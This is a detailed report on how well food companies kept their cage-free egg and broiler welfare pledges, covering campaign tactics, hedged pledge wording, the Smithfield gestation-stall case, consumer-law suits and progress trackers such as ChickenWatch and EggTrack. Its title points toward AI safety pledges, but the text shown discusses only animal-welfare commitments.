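# Whether Companies Keep Animal-Welfare Pledges, and What This Predicts for AI Safety Pledges

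## Cages, broilers and the campaigns that won the pledges

A cage-free pledge is a food company's public statement that it will stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by a stated year. Animal-welfare groups began winning these pledges in large numbers in 2015. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of such groups, counts more than 2,750 companies worldwide that have now made one, including McDonald's and Walmart. Hundreds of companies have also pledged better conditions for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. The most common deadline was 2025 for eggs and 2026 for broilers, so anyone can now compare the pledges with what the companies did.

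### Battery cages, enriched cages and barns

A battery cage is a small wire cage that holds several hens and little besides feed and water. Shields, Shapiro and Rowan (2017), in *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*, reported that American cages held five to eight birds each, with 67 square inches for each white hen under the egg industry's guideline. For comparison, a sheet of notebook paper covers 94 square inches. Farms stack the cages four or five tiers high, and a single barn may hold hundreds of thousands of hens.

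Cages spread because they make eggs cheap. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, traced them to a 1931 trial in which a Pennsylvania metalworker named Milton Arndt kept 220 birds outdoors and 220 in indoor cages. The caged birds ate less and laid more. Cages also have some advantages for the hens, and *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* lists a stable pecking order and low mortality among them.

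*Opinion of Belgian Egg Farmers on Hen Welfare* reports that enriched cages in Europe provide 750 square centimeters per hen, compared with 550 in the older battery cages. They usually hold 10 to 50 birds and include a nest box, litter and at least 15 centimeters of perch per hen. The European Union has allowed only this kind of cage since 2012, and Canada's egg industry has largely moved to it. A company that buys eggs from hens in enriched cages has not gone cage-free.

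Cage-free hens live loose in groups of hundreds or thousands. Many cage-free barns are aviaries, which *Maternal age and maternal environment affect stress reactivity* describes as having nests, perches and foraging material on several levels. Hens there can walk, flap their wings and forage. Cage-free hens may never go outdoors, and the barns can cause other welfare problems, such as the dust and ammonia that *Air Quality in Alternative Housing Systems* examines. Bollard and Buckland, who support the campaigns, say the most thorough comparison so far still rates cage-free housing as far better than cages for welfare.

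Advocates targeted cages because the harm is easy to see and the remedy is a single change that buyers can specify in their orders. The campaigners whom Shields and colleagues describe had deliberately limited their work to a few kinds of confinement that the public could quickly understand. Public opinion also favored them. The Humane League's *These Household Brands Broke Their Word* (2026) cites a survey in which 85% of Americans opposed keeping hens in cages.

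### How a campaign runs

A corporate campaign starts in private. At the Humane Society of the United States, now called Humane World for Animals, the first step was a polite letter to the chief executive. Some companies agreed to meet straight away, and a few of those meetings led fairly directly to a new policy and a joint press release. When a company ignored the letter, the Humane Society would buy $2,000 of its shares, and after holding them for a year, it could submit a proposal to the shareholders' meeting. These proposals almost never won a majority, but they got the subject in front of the company's leaders and into the news.

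If that failed, campaigners targeted the company's brand. The warehouse chain Costco, for example, had promised in 2007 to go cage-free but had never set a date, and in 2015 it would not discuss one. That summer the Humane Society released undercover video from a Pennsylvania farm that supplied Costco, where hens crowded into battery cages laid eggs for cartons that showed hens in a pasture. The group also filed a shareholder proposal, set up a campaign website and recruited Ryan Gosling and Brad Pitt to speak out. Costco renewed its promise in December. This account gives the campaigners' side, since it comes from Shields and colleagues, who worked for the Humane Society and its international arm.

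Both sides understand that advocates will end their campaign against a company once it pledges, and advocates have become stricter about which pledges they accept. Abraham Rowe, then a campaigns manager at Mercy For Animals, told the researcher Šimčikas that a broiler pledge no longer ends a campaign if it falls short of the full request (*Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments*, 2019).

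Several groups do this work, using different tactics. Mercy For Animals became known for undercover investigations. The Humane League specializes in public pressure, and in 2016 it founded the Open Wing Alliance, which now includes 84 organizations in 72 countries. Compassion in World Farming prefers cooperation. It finds suppliers for companies, gives awards to those that do well, and runs EggTrack, a public record of large firms' progress. Animal Equality, which began in Spain in 2006, combines investigations with campaigns in Europe, the Americas and India. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence on corporate campaigns, describes this mix as "good cop" and "bad cop". A company that has just dealt with a confrontational group is often more willing to talk to a cooperative one.

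### The wave of 2015 to 2017

In 2012, a cage-free America looked unlikely. Even the Humane Society was backing a federal bill, together with the egg producers' trade association, that would have moved the industry to enriched cages. The beef and pork lobbies blocked the bill because they feared it would set a precedent. By 2014, only 6% of American hens lived outside cages.

On September 9, 2015, McDonald's, which was buying about two billion eggs a year, pledged to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. Nearly a hundred large companies adopted similar policies in the following months. Supermarkets held back at first, arguing that shoppers should have the choice. Walmart, which sells a quarter of all American groceries, set a 2025 target on April 5, 2016, and within three weeks, 14 of the 15 largest grocery chains had set dates. The last one, Publix, followed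 in July, after the Humane Society made a television commercial about twenty people stuck in an elevator.

Bollard (2019), in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, counted more than 300 American companies that pledged to go cage-free between 2015 and 2017, with over 240 million hens in their supply chains. Lewis Bollard directs farm-animal grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of this campaigning. He estimated that fewer than fifty full-time advocates had campaigned for the pledges, and that meeting their demands would cost the egg industry $7 billion to $9.5 billion.

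Faunalytics reviews the evidence that the campaigns caused the pledges, most of it from a 2018 study by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge. Many companies announced pledges right after a campaign had targeted them, many did so in joint press releases with the campaigners, and when campaigns paused, the pledges stopped coming. That is fairly persuasive for case studies, but no one has a database of which companies the groups approached, when and how. Egg prices may also explain at least some of the pledges. Šimčikas points out that bird flu had made ordinary eggs very expensive around 2015. The price gap between ordinary and cage-free eggs nearly closed, shoppers bought more cage-free eggs, and retailers saw those sales jump in the same months that advocates were asking for pledges. Going cage-free seemed to cost almost nothing extra. Prices then fell, and many shoppers went back to ordinary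 eggs. Some companies had probably pledged because of market conditions that lasted about a year.

The campaigns also spread abroad, and by 2017 advocates had won more than 800 pledges outside the United States. Several British retailers promised in 2016 to stop selling caged eggs by 2025, according to Compassion in Food Business' *Ten years on, UK retailers face scrutiny from animal welfare groups* (2025). The caterers Compass and Sodexo extended their policies worldwide, and Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican company and the world's largest baker, promised to switch entirely to cage-free eggs. The Humane League counts more than 165 companies that now have pledges covering every country where they buy eggs. Those pledges are the hardest to keep because they include countries where almost nobody was producing cage-free eggs when the companies signed.

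### Why so many deadlines fell in 2025

More than 1,000 cage-free pledges, about 40% of the world total, came due in 2025. McDonald's had given itself ten years, which ended in 2025, Walmart picked the same year, and after that it was the obvious date to give. Faunalytics says that companies set many of these deadlines in response to campaign pressure, or to match a benchmark, without working out a realistic timeline. The Humane League (2025) replies that the companies chose every deadline themselves. Both are right, since no advocate could impose a date, but a company facing protests without a supply plan will tend to choose the same date as its competitors.

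Supermarkets had another reason to move together, since a chain that stops selling cheap caged eggs before its rivals do may lose customers to them. Caputo, Staples and colleagues (2023) report in *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production* that egg producers told them about a retailer whose egg sales dropped when it tried this. The researchers also found what they call an "agreed-upon, soft commitment" among the large chains to switch in January 2026. Such an arrangement protects each chain from having to go first, but it also gives none of them much reason to start early and lets each excuse itself if the others delay.

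Ten years does not seem to have been too short in itself. The leading American restaurant and convenience-store chains that finished the switch took 6.57 years on average, according to a Humane League figure reported by Faunalytics, though this leaves out the chains that never finished. But supply could not grow all at once, and Bollard warned in 2019 that there would not be enough cage-free eggs if every buyer waited until 2025. He wanted companies to set milestones, and cited as an example the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, which had promised to convert four of its American chains by the end of 2022 and the other two by 2025. In December 2024 Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline by seven years.

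### The company promises and the farmer builds

Most of the companies that pledged, including McDonald's, do not own hens. Their egg suppliers have to remove the cages or build new barns, and borrow the money to do it.

In 2022, Caputo and colleagues interviewed seven American egg producers, who together accounted for more than a quarter of the industry, and then surveyed 29. All seven said they would not build cage-free housing on the strength of retailers' voluntary pledges. A cage-free system needs at least twice the capital of a caged one, and banks want to see a long-term buyer before they lend. Young hens also need their own cage-free housing, because birds that don't learn early to move up and down an aviary will not learn later. Construction takes two to three years, but the most common contract for cage-free eggs lasted two years.

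So the retailers were waiting for more supply from farmers, who were waiting for orders. The pledges required about 75% of the American flock to be cage-free by January 2026, but the producers in the survey expected only 51%. The egg producers' association and the grocers' association, which both had reason to welcome later deadlines, paid for part of the study. Even so, the producers' forecast was close, if slightly high. Faunalytics puts the share at 46%.

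Farmers were once less wary. In October 2015, weeks after the McDonald's announcement, two of the largest producers announced a joint cage-free operation in Texas for 2.9 million hens, and others expanded too. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, there were suddenly too many cage-free ones, and producers cut back their plans or dropped them. That experience probably accounts for some of what Caputo and colleagues heard. *From cages to cage-free* found similar uncertainty among some Chinese producers, interviewed before the 2025 deadline. They did not know when the corporate buyers would come or what they would pay, and one farmer had installed an aviary mainly to find out.

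Advocates answer that a buyer the size of Walmart can create supply by signing long contracts and sharing the cost. The producers' own statements support this, since every cage-free project under way among the seven had a customer backing it. Contracts help farmers get bank loans in a way that press releases do not.

### The compliance gap

The compliance gap is the difference between what companies pledged to do by a date and what they had done by then. Marriott, for example, pledged to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. According to the company's own figures for that year, quoted in the campaigners' press release *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), 91% of egg spending was cage-free at the hotels it manages in the United States and 59% at those in Greater China. The gaps were therefore 9 and 41 percentage points. For the American flock as a whole, the gap was 29 points, since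 75% of hens needed to be cage-free to meet the pledges and 46% were.

Part of the gap comes from the bargain that ends a campaign. A campaigning group can offer a company one thing it badly wants, an end to bad publicity. The group provides this on the day of the pledge, often with public praise, in return for a promise whose main cost falls up to ten years later, quite possibly under a different chief executive. Šimčikas wrote in 2019 that once a pledge is in place, there is "nothing concrete to campaign for".

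His main example is a broiler pledge by the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. After a campaign in 2010, the company promised higher welfare for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years, and Compassion in World Farming gave it an award. Eight years later, less than a fifth of its chicken met the standard, and Sainsbury's abandoned the promise. Advocates protested, but as far as Šimčikas could tell, the protests died down without winning anything new.

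Groups can regain leverage by campaigning again. When Marriott and Hilton fell short on early pledges, The Humane League campaigned against both and won broader promises on tighter schedules; Hilton held out for less than a day. But these were single companies that had missed a deadline in a quiet year. Šimčikas worried that if hundreds missed the same deadline, each brand would get only a small share of the bad press, and the public might blame business in general or see it as a failure of the animal movement. The fifty or so advocates behind the American wave had won by targeting companies one at a time. There are more advocates now, though still fewer than a thousand worldwide by Bollard and Buckland's estimate, and they can't use that method when so many companies miss a deadline together.

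The people who evaluated and funded these campaigns knew most of this early on. By 2016, Bollard was calling enforcement "a serious concern." Founders Pledge estimated a 60% chance that companies would keep cage-free pledges and a 30% chance that they would keep broiler pledges. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, assumed about 53% for welfare pledges of any kind. The cage-free estimate was close, since by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges then due. Both evaluators rated the campaigns very cost-effective because each pledge covered so many hens that the campaigns would be worthwhile even if companies broke a good share of their pledges.

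## What the pledges promised: firm wording and escape clauses

Some of the companies that missed the 2025 deadline had worded their pledges to allow for missing it, while others had promised outright to meet it. A pledge's wording affects both what counts as breaking it and the chances of taking the company to court.

### Promises, goals and aspirations

A company that makes a promise states what it will do, and on the due date anyone can check whether it did. A goal is weaker because the company states only what it is trying to achieve, so it can fall short without having been dishonest, provided it tried. An aspiration is weaker still, because a company can aspire to something without any plan to achieve it. Companies use these words loosely, and some have used all of them for the same pledge.

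McDonald's said in 2015 that it would "fully transition" to cage-free eggs, according to WATTAgNet's *McDonald's transitioning to cage-free eggs in US, Canada*. Fortune's *Coming to a McDonald's near you* (2015) reported the same terms, and neither account mentions a condition on supply, price or demand. The pledge covered every American and Canadian restaurant. McDonald's had been buying only about 13 million cage-free eggs a year, less than 1% of its total. The company reached 100% cage-free two years early, according to Faunalytics' *2025 Cage-Free Deadline Looms For U.S. Restaurants*.

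Walmart's April 2016 pledge sounded just as firm in the headlines. *Walmart Is the Latest Retailer to Make a Cage-Free Egg Vow* (Kell, 2016) quoted the company's chief sustainability officer calling it a "commitment", and the president of the Humane Society declared the debate over. Walmart specified housing with nests, perches and one square foot of space per hen. But it said it would meet the 2025 date based on "available supply, affordability and customer demand", which left open whether it would buy only eggs from such housing.

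In August 2022 Walmart admitted that it would probably miss the date, and it set no new one. The following spring, its web page *Animal Welfare* (2023) listed the pledge as a "goal", with the original conditions and a new one about changes in regulation. Over three years, cage-free eggs had gone from 18% to 20% to 21% of shell-egg sales at Walmart stores, and from 30% to 41% at Sam's Club, its warehouse chain.

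On the current version of its *Animal Welfare* page, Walmart reports that cage-free eggs made up 30.4% of egg sales at Walmart stores and 67.0% at Sam's Club at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, just after the deadline. It now calls the 2025 target an "aspiration" that it did not achieve. At the pace of the last three years, Walmart stores would reach the target in about 2048. The 30.4% may slightly overstate the share of eggs sold that were cage-free, because in 2023 Walmart was calculating its percentages from customer spending, and cage-free eggs usually cost more.

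### Ways out of a pledge

Conditions like Walmart's are the most visible kind of escape clause. Target made its 2016 pledge "based on available supply" and later announced that it would miss the goal (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Target won't meet its cage-free egg goal in 2025*, 2024). None of these conditions includes a number. Walmart never stated how many cage-free eggs would count as enough supply or what price difference would count as affordable, so the company alone decides whether the condition is met.

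A large grocer also has considerable control over the conditions in its pledge. It sets the shelf price, and its contracts can create new supply. The condition on customer demand is the oddest, because the pledge was to stop selling caged eggs, and some shoppers will pick the cheaper carton as long as a store offers both kinds. A grocer that waits for them to stop asking for caged eggs has agreed to little more than selling what people buy.

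Other pledges are vague about what they cover. Compassion in World Farming has complained that many companies do not specify which eggs, products, brands or countries they mean. Walmart referred in 2016 to its whole "egg supply chain", but its published figures cover only shell eggs, not the eggs in the cakes and mayonnaise it sells. Sam's Club can truthfully say that all its own-brand shell eggs are cage-free, though eggs from caged hens make up a third of its total shell-egg sales.

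Companies can also change the wording afterwards. The discount grocer Aldi promised in 2016 to be 100% cage-free by 2025. Animal Outlook, an advocacy group that is now suing the company, alleges that Aldi repeated the pledge in 2018, made it depend on supply, regulation and consumer demand in 2019, and had quietly deleted it from its welfare policy by 2025. Shaw Local's *Animal rights group sues Batavia-based Aldi* (2026) sets out these allegations; Aldi's lawyer did not respond to its request for comment. Kroger was "on track" in a report published in 2021, but the next year it set a new target of 70% by 2030.

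Adding a condition later seems worse than including one from the start. Campaigners could read Walmart's conditions in April 2016 and decide whether to accept them. When a company adds a condition three years later, it has already benefited from the original promise, and the campaigners have moved on to other companies. In 2022, WATTAgNet, which covers the egg industry, published a commentary predicting that more grocers would add phrases such as "depending on supply" to their pledges.

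### Smithfield and the gestation stall

The subtlest way to escape a pledge is to keep it but change what its key term means. The best-documented example began before the wave of cage-free pledges, in January 2007, when Smithfield Foods, the world's largest pork producer, announced that within ten years it would replace "individual gestation stalls" with group pens on all the sow farms it owned. A gestation stall, or gestation crate, is a metal enclosure too narrow for a sow to turn around in. Producers keep sows in them during pregnancy, which lasts about 16 weeks, according to The Pig Site's *Smithfield Phases Out Gestation Stalls* (2007). The Humane Society took the announcement to mean the end of the crates and called it an "earthquake in the pig industry", according to Progressive Grocer's *Smithfield Moves to House Pregnant Sows in More Humane Group Pens*.

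Two years later, Smithfield gave up the 2017 deadline. *Smithfield Delays Gestation Stall Program* (American Association of Swine Veterinarians, 2009) reported that the company cited financial losses and that the conversion would cost about $300 million. Smithfield restored the deadline in December 2011, a month after the Humane Society accused it of deceptive claims in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets.

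The wording then began to shift. In a press release, Smithfield Foods (2013) still mentioned phasing out gestation stalls, but "in favor of group housing for pregnant sows". By January 2018, the company was describing its commitment without mentioning the stalls. In a release carried as AASV's *Smithfield Foods Achieves Industry-Leading Animal Care Commitment* (2018), its chief executive said, "We keep our promises," and the company announced that it had fulfilled its commitment to provide group housing for pregnant sows on its American farms, at a cost of more than $360 million.

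Smithfield still kept each sow in a stall for four to six weeks after insemination, a quarter to three-eighths of a pregnancy. It called these "individual stalls for breeding" and said they helped sows conceive. The Humane Society of the United States sued in Washington, D.C., in October 2021, and a year later Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case. Meat+Poultry's *Smithfield's motion to dismiss a case over gestation crate use denied* quotes the Humane Society as saying the judge agreed that the company's statements could lead a reasonable consumer to think it no longer used the crates. By the time the two sides settled, the Humane Society says, Smithfield had started telling shoppers and investors about the weeks in crates.

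So no court decided whether Smithfield had kept its pledge. By the 2007 wording it had not, because it said it would phase out the stalls and still uses them. But it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and its sows now spend most of each pregnancy in groups. Classifying the pledge as simply "kept" or "broken" would therefore be inaccurate.

### Why a pledge is rarely a contract

A contract needs two sides that each give something. Most welfare pledges are announcements to the public, which gave nothing in return. Campaigners did stop campaigning in return, but usually under an informal understanding rather than a signed agreement. It would also be hard to put a monetary value on what an advocacy group loses when a company keeps buying eggs from caged hens.

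American courts will sometimes enforce a promise even if nothing was given in return, as long as someone reasonably relied on it and lost out. The most likely claimant would be a farmer who built a cage-free barn because of a retailer's pledge. But the producers whom Caputo and colleagues interviewed said they would not build because of a pledge alone. A farmer who had insisted on a purchase contract could sue over that contract instead. And if the retailer's pledge was "based on available supply", anyone would find it difficult to argue that they had reasonably relied on it.

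### What consumer and securities law can reach

Under consumer-protection law, a plaintiff can sue over a statement that would mislead a reasonable shopper, even without a contract. Several of the relevant cases are in Washington, D.C., where nonprofit groups can sue on the public's behalf. The main precedent there is the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). Coca-Cola had announced environmental targets, including fully recyclable packaging by 2025, and an environmental group argued that the company did not seriously intend to meet them. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought courts could not judge whether a company was really committed to such aims, but the appeals court revived it. The appeals judges reasoned that even an aspirational statement can mislead if shoppers take it to mean that the company is acting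 on it. *Coca-Cola must once again face sustainable lawsuit*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, summarizes the ruling.

In February 2025 Judge Julie Becker of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss a case against the meat company Tyson Foods, which had advertised a plan to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Tyson pointed to the $42 million it had invested in better practices and the 25 years it still had left. Becker answered in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* that the date did not matter, because the question was whether Tyson was taking realistic steps toward the target it had advertised, and consumers could not see how far those steps fell short. She did not find that Tyson had misled anyone, since a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's facts are true. The same argument could apply to a grocer that advertised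 a 2025 cage-free target and did little to arrange a supply of cage-free eggs.

Tyson settled and agreed to stop making the claims, according to Earthjustice's *Tyson Foods Agrees to Stop Making 'Net-zero' and 'Climate-smart Beef' Claims*. The meatpacker JBS reached a similar settlement with New York's attorney general in November 2025 over its net-zero target. A court had earlier dismissed the state's complaint but allowed a new one, and JBS admitted no wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meatpacker JBS to Pay $1.1 Million to Settle New York Climate Suit* (2025). JBS agreed to put $1.1 million into climate-friendly farming in the state and to call its target a "goal" instead of a "commitment" or "pledge". Food Dive noted that the company's website now uses the word "ambition".

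Smithfield, Tyson and JBS all changed what they told the public, but none of them had to do what it had originally promised. Consumer law is seriously limited as a way to enforce welfare pledges because, although it can stop a company from taking credit for a promise it isn't keeping, the company can comply by dropping the promise. If more of these suits succeed, some companies will probably work harder to keep their pledges, and others will probably word them as ambitions from the start.

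The Aldi suit, which Animal Outlook filed in Washington on March 20, 2026, directly tests a cage-free pledge. The group relies on the deleted promise and on Aldi's endorsement of the Five Freedoms, a widely used list of welfare principles that includes the freedom to express normal behavior, which hens in battery cages lack. Animal Outlook demands that Aldi either fulfill its commitments or stop making such claims, according to the group's own account (Carter, *Lawsuit Against ALDI*). The court set a scheduling conference for August 14, and no ruling has been reported.

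Kroger has faced more criticism than legal trouble over its pledge. For *Cracking Down on Kroger*, Adcox and Jeanty (2023) surveyed 646 of its customers for the polling group Data for Progress. The State Impact Center hosts the paper, but it is an opinion poll, not a legal analysis. Of those surveyed, 42% said they would lose trust in a grocer that went back on a cage-free promise, and 39% said they would be more likely to shop elsewhere. Such answers are a poor guide to how people actually shop. The poll also found that 41% believed "Farm Fresh" eggs came from uncaged hens. Adcox and Jeanty conclude that over 40% of Kroger's customers are buying caged eggs by mistake. That does not follow, because they asked what the label meant, not which eggs people bought.

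Michigan's attorney general cited the poll in a letter asking Kroger for clearer signs in its stores, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Department of the Attorney General Sends Letter to Kroger Co* (2023). A shopper later brought a proposed class action over the words "farm fresh", which Judge Kocoras dismissed in August 2024. Alberta Farmer Express reported in *U.S. grocer Kroger wins dismissal of 'farm fresh' egg lawsuit* that he distinguished the phrase from terms such as "cage-free" that describe how hens live. The case was about a label and did not address the abandoned pledge. More specific descriptions are riskier. Eggland's Best, which had put on its cartons that its hens were "free to roam in a pleasant, natural environment", failed to get a similar suit dismissed, according to Inside Class Actions' *Eggland's Best Can't Scramble Cage-Free Consumer Class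 Action, Illinois Court Rules* (2026).

Securities law probably covers fewer pledges because it protects investors. A false statement has to matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares, and few people consider Walmart's egg policy when valuing the company. American law also gives some protection to forecasts that come with clear warnings, so a condition on supply or demand may help the company here too. The Smithfield complaint is the encouraging example for advocates. *McDonald's pork provider Smithfield pledges gestation crate phase-out* (Hsu, 2011) reported that the company restored its deadline on a conference call with investors. But the Humane Society was also campaigning against Smithfield in other ways, and the recession that Smithfield had blamed was over, so the complaint may not have been the reason.

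### Do hedged pledges fail more often?

McDonald's made an unconditional promise and kept it, while Walmart and Target made conditional ones and did not. It is unclear whether the conditions were to blame, because no one appears to have sorted the pledges by their wording and compared the results. The evidence consists of individual companies, and several of them don't fit this pattern.

If Animal Outlook has the history right, Aldi's pledge had no conditions for its first three years, but Aldi still buys eggs from caged hens. Smithfield's 2007 pledge had no exception for hard times, but the company postponed it when it started losing money. Walmart stores and Sam's Club had the same owner and identical conditions, but one chain got more than twice as far toward meeting its pledge as the other. Costco's first promise, in 2007, had no deadline, but 97% of the shell eggs it sold in fiscal 2022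 were cage-free, as were 92% the year after, when bird flu had cut supply.

A company's type of business seems to affect whether it keeps its pledge at least as much as the wording does. McDonald's sells its eggs in sandwiches, so customers never see caged and cage-free prices side by side. Supermarket customers do, and in August 2024 the difference was about 26 cents a dozen, by the Star Tribune's figures. Supermarkets also sell brands they don't own, and more than a dozen states did not let low-income mothers buy cage-free eggs with federal food benefits. The drugstore chains CVS and Walgreens, which few people choose for their eggs, went fully cage-free years early.

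A large grocer therefore had good reason in 2016 to expect trouble and to write conditions into its pledge, and the same trouble could have made it miss its target with or without those conditions. A researcher would need to compare a fair number of grocers with similar costs but different wording to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the trouble. Aldi before 2019 may be one useful case, and it suggests that firm wording alone is not enough to make a company keep its pledge.

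Conditions may still do some harm, because they give executives an excuse and make it harder for campaigners to call a missed target a broken promise. But when Kroger dropped its target, it gave much the same reasons as Walmart, and Smithfield said it lacked the money even though its pledge had no clause allowing that excuse. Companies evidently do not need an escape clause to make excuses. The conditions were probably more useful as a warning. Walmart knew more about its costs and customers than any advocate did, and in April 2016 it was already unwilling to promise that it would meet its target.

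## How progress is tracked and whether public reporting helps

No public authority checks whether a company has kept a voluntary cage-free pledge. Almost all information about compliance comes from the companies' own statements, which advocacy groups collect and count. Many of these groups also campaigned for the pledges, so they have reasons both to be strict with companies and to show donors a high success rate.

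### Who keeps the count

The most complete list of pledges is ChickenWatch, the Open Wing Alliance's public database. Each row is one pledge, so a company with separate pledges for eggs and broilers, or for different countries, has several rows. A row gives the pledge's terms, its deadline, the date advocates won it (under the heading "Victory date") and links to, or screenshots of, any progress the company has published. Each pledge has one of three labels: "Not Reporting", "Reporting" or "Reporting Fulfilled". Anyone can submit an update.

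A company's own statement is usually enough for its pledge to be labeled fulfilled. Faunalytics lists three ways advocates confirm that a company has fulfilled a pledge: they read what it has published, ask a supplier, or look at an outside audit. But a cage-free pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. The Better Chicken Commitment is stricter because it includes outside auditing in the pledge. Chicken Watch has no column for audits or for how many eggs a company buys.

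The Open Wing Alliance uses this database for its yearly fulfillment rate, which covers every pledge due by the end of the previous year. The alliance's *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) classifies these pledges as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or lacking any public report. Pledges fulfilled late count the same as those fulfilled on time, so the rate for a given set of pledges can keep rising. For pledges due by 2023, the rate rose from 89% when the alliance published its count to 93% later, according to a reply under *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*.

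The count also gives a small bakery chain the same weight as Walmart. Betts (2025) announced the next year's result in *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*. A reader pointed out that 92% would overstate progress if the companies with the most eggs fulfilled fewer pledges. The reader also noticed that the alliance had moved its cutoff from April to July, which gave companies three extra months. Betts answered that workload caused the delay and that the April figures would have shown a rise too. The point about size is more serious, since Walmart is among the companies that fell short.

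EggTrack, which Compassion in World Farming started in 2017, covers fewer companies in more detail. The group selects companies by size, egg use, market influence and deadline, and asks each to publish the percentage of its eggs that are cage-free, according to its *EggTrack* page. EggTrack uses only public figures. The latest edition covers 852 pledges by 602 companies and gives an average of 85% cage-free, up from 75% in 2023, according to Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*.

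Percentages let readers distinguish a company that narrowly missed its pledge from one that has hardly started. British Baker reports that for 29% of missed 2025 pledges, the company was already at least three-quarters cage-free. EggTrack is not an independent check on Chicken Watch, because both rely on company statements and Chicken Watch sometimes links to an EggTrack report as proof, as it does for McDonald's in France. EggTrack lists 48% of pledges as fulfilled and Chicken Watch lists 64%. The figures differ partly because EggTrack's covers only pledges due in 2025, while Chicken Watch's includes earlier ones.

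The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare is broader, rating 149 large food companies each year on their policies and performance for all farm animals. Food Ingredients First's *Report flags gap between animal welfare pledges and action* gives its latest results. Of 139 companies that use eggs, 98 report progress toward going cage-free, but of the 96 with a cage-free target, only 17 have eliminated cages. The benchmark also grades each company's impact from A to F, and almost 90% got an E or F. These grades mean there is limited or no evidence that a company has put its policies into practice, so a company that follows its policies but publishes little could get the same grade as one that does nothing.

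Scorecards are partly a campaign tool. The Humane League's *Fair and Fowl* (2025) names the best and worst company in each sector, and its "worst of the worst" included Radisson Hotels and Puratos, a bakery supplier. Investors can also apply pressure. The Accountability Board, an American nonprofit, buys shares in food companies and files shareholder proposals, some of which ask for progress figures. If a proposal succeeds, the company still calculates the percentage itself, though misleading shareholders may be legally riskier than misleading campaigners.

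### What the percentages leave out

Companies don't all measure the same thing. Marriott reports shares of its egg spending, while the hotel group IHG reports the share of its hotels that comply. The caterer Sodexo is at 99% for shell eggs in Britain and Ireland but only 59% for egg products, such as liquid and dried egg, so its apparent progress depends on which figure a reader sees.

A cage-free percentage also doesn't measure conditions inside the barn. Some farms use "combination" systems, which have doors on each level that can shut the hens in. Compassion in World Farming does not accept these systems as cage-free and asks companies to rule them out in writing. A buyer without such a rule could count eggs from these systems as cage-free, and someone would have to visit the farm to find out whether the doors were closed.

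The biggest omission from EggTrack's averages is the companies that publish nothing. In 2023, companies had reported on 74% of the American pledges in EggTrack, and those pledges averaged 73% cage-free. The average for all the American pledges would have been 54% if the unreported pledges were at 0%, and 80% if they were at 100%. For pledges covering a company's eggs worldwide, the same calculation gives a range from 36% to 80%.

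When Open Philanthropy compares supermarkets, it assumes that retailers that don't report have made 0% progress, and calls this conservative. This is probably more accurate than leaving them out, but some companies make progress without reporting it. In the discussion of *Cage free in the US*, a campaigner says Trader Joe's seems to be moving toward cage-free eggs, judging partly by the signs in its stores, although it has not published its progress. McDonald's once told Bloomberg that it had nothing to report except its 2025 deadline, but it kept its pledge.

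### Reporting rates since 2018

*Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments* noted that only 27% of the American companies in EggTrack reported any progress in 2018, compared with 75% in Europe. Even in Europe, only 43% reported on their whole egg supply. Šimčikas suspected that many American companies did not want to publish how little progress they had made. Most of their deadlines were also years away, and Compassion in World Farming (2019) found that companies reported more as their deadlines approached.

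The American reporting rate then rose quickly. Across all regions, 63% of tracked companies reported in 2020 and 71% in 2021, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Latest EggTrack highlights cage-free progress* (2021). By 2023, companies were reporting on about 72% of pledges overall. The rate was 74% for American pledges and 75% for European ones, but only 60% for those in Asia and the Pacific and 56% for worldwide pledges. The Business Benchmark, which uses a different list of companies, found a rate of 71% in 2025.

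The share of large companies that don't report progress has stayed at about three in ten since 2021. The comparison is rough, because EggTrack covered 219 companies in 2021 and now covers 602, and the added companies may be more or less likely to report. Not reporting is much more common for broiler pledges. Of the companies whose Better Chicken Commitment was due by 2025, 76% had not publicly reported any progress.

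The Humane League's *Eggsposé* (2026) found that some American manufacturers had stopped reporting altogether and others had removed their policies. Leach (2026), in *Canadian consumers deserve proof, not promises, on animal welfare*, found that nearly 80% of 46 large companies in Canada reported on at least one welfare pledge, but a company could meet that test by publishing its cage-free figure and reporting nothing on chicken welfare.

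### Cage-free credits

A cage-free credit lets a company pay for cage-free production outside its own supply chain. Suppose a hotel group in Asia uses 300,000 eggs a year, about what 1,000 hens lay. It can find cage-free suppliers for 186,000 eggs, or 62%. It keeps buying the other 114,000 from farms that cage their hens, and buys the same number of credits from a cage-free farm elsewhere. That farm sells its eggs on the ordinary market, where they might not fetch a higher price, and the credits help cover its higher costs. The hotel group then reports 62% physical cage-free eggs and 38% credits.

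Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in airports, stations and other travel hubs, reported this split for Asia. In February 2026, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that the company had fulfilled its pledge to use only cage-free eggs worldwide. It was the first company to report credits as part of full worldwide fulfillment. Others may follow, since the caterers Compass and Aramark had already said they would use credits (Sarfas, 2025: *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

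Advocates have a practical reason to accept credits. In the example, the group pays for cage-free housing for 1,000 hens, the same number as if it bought every egg directly. The money can also reach farmers in countries that have few cage-free eggs for sale. Sodexo has instead postponed its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing, which does nothing for hens there in the meantime.

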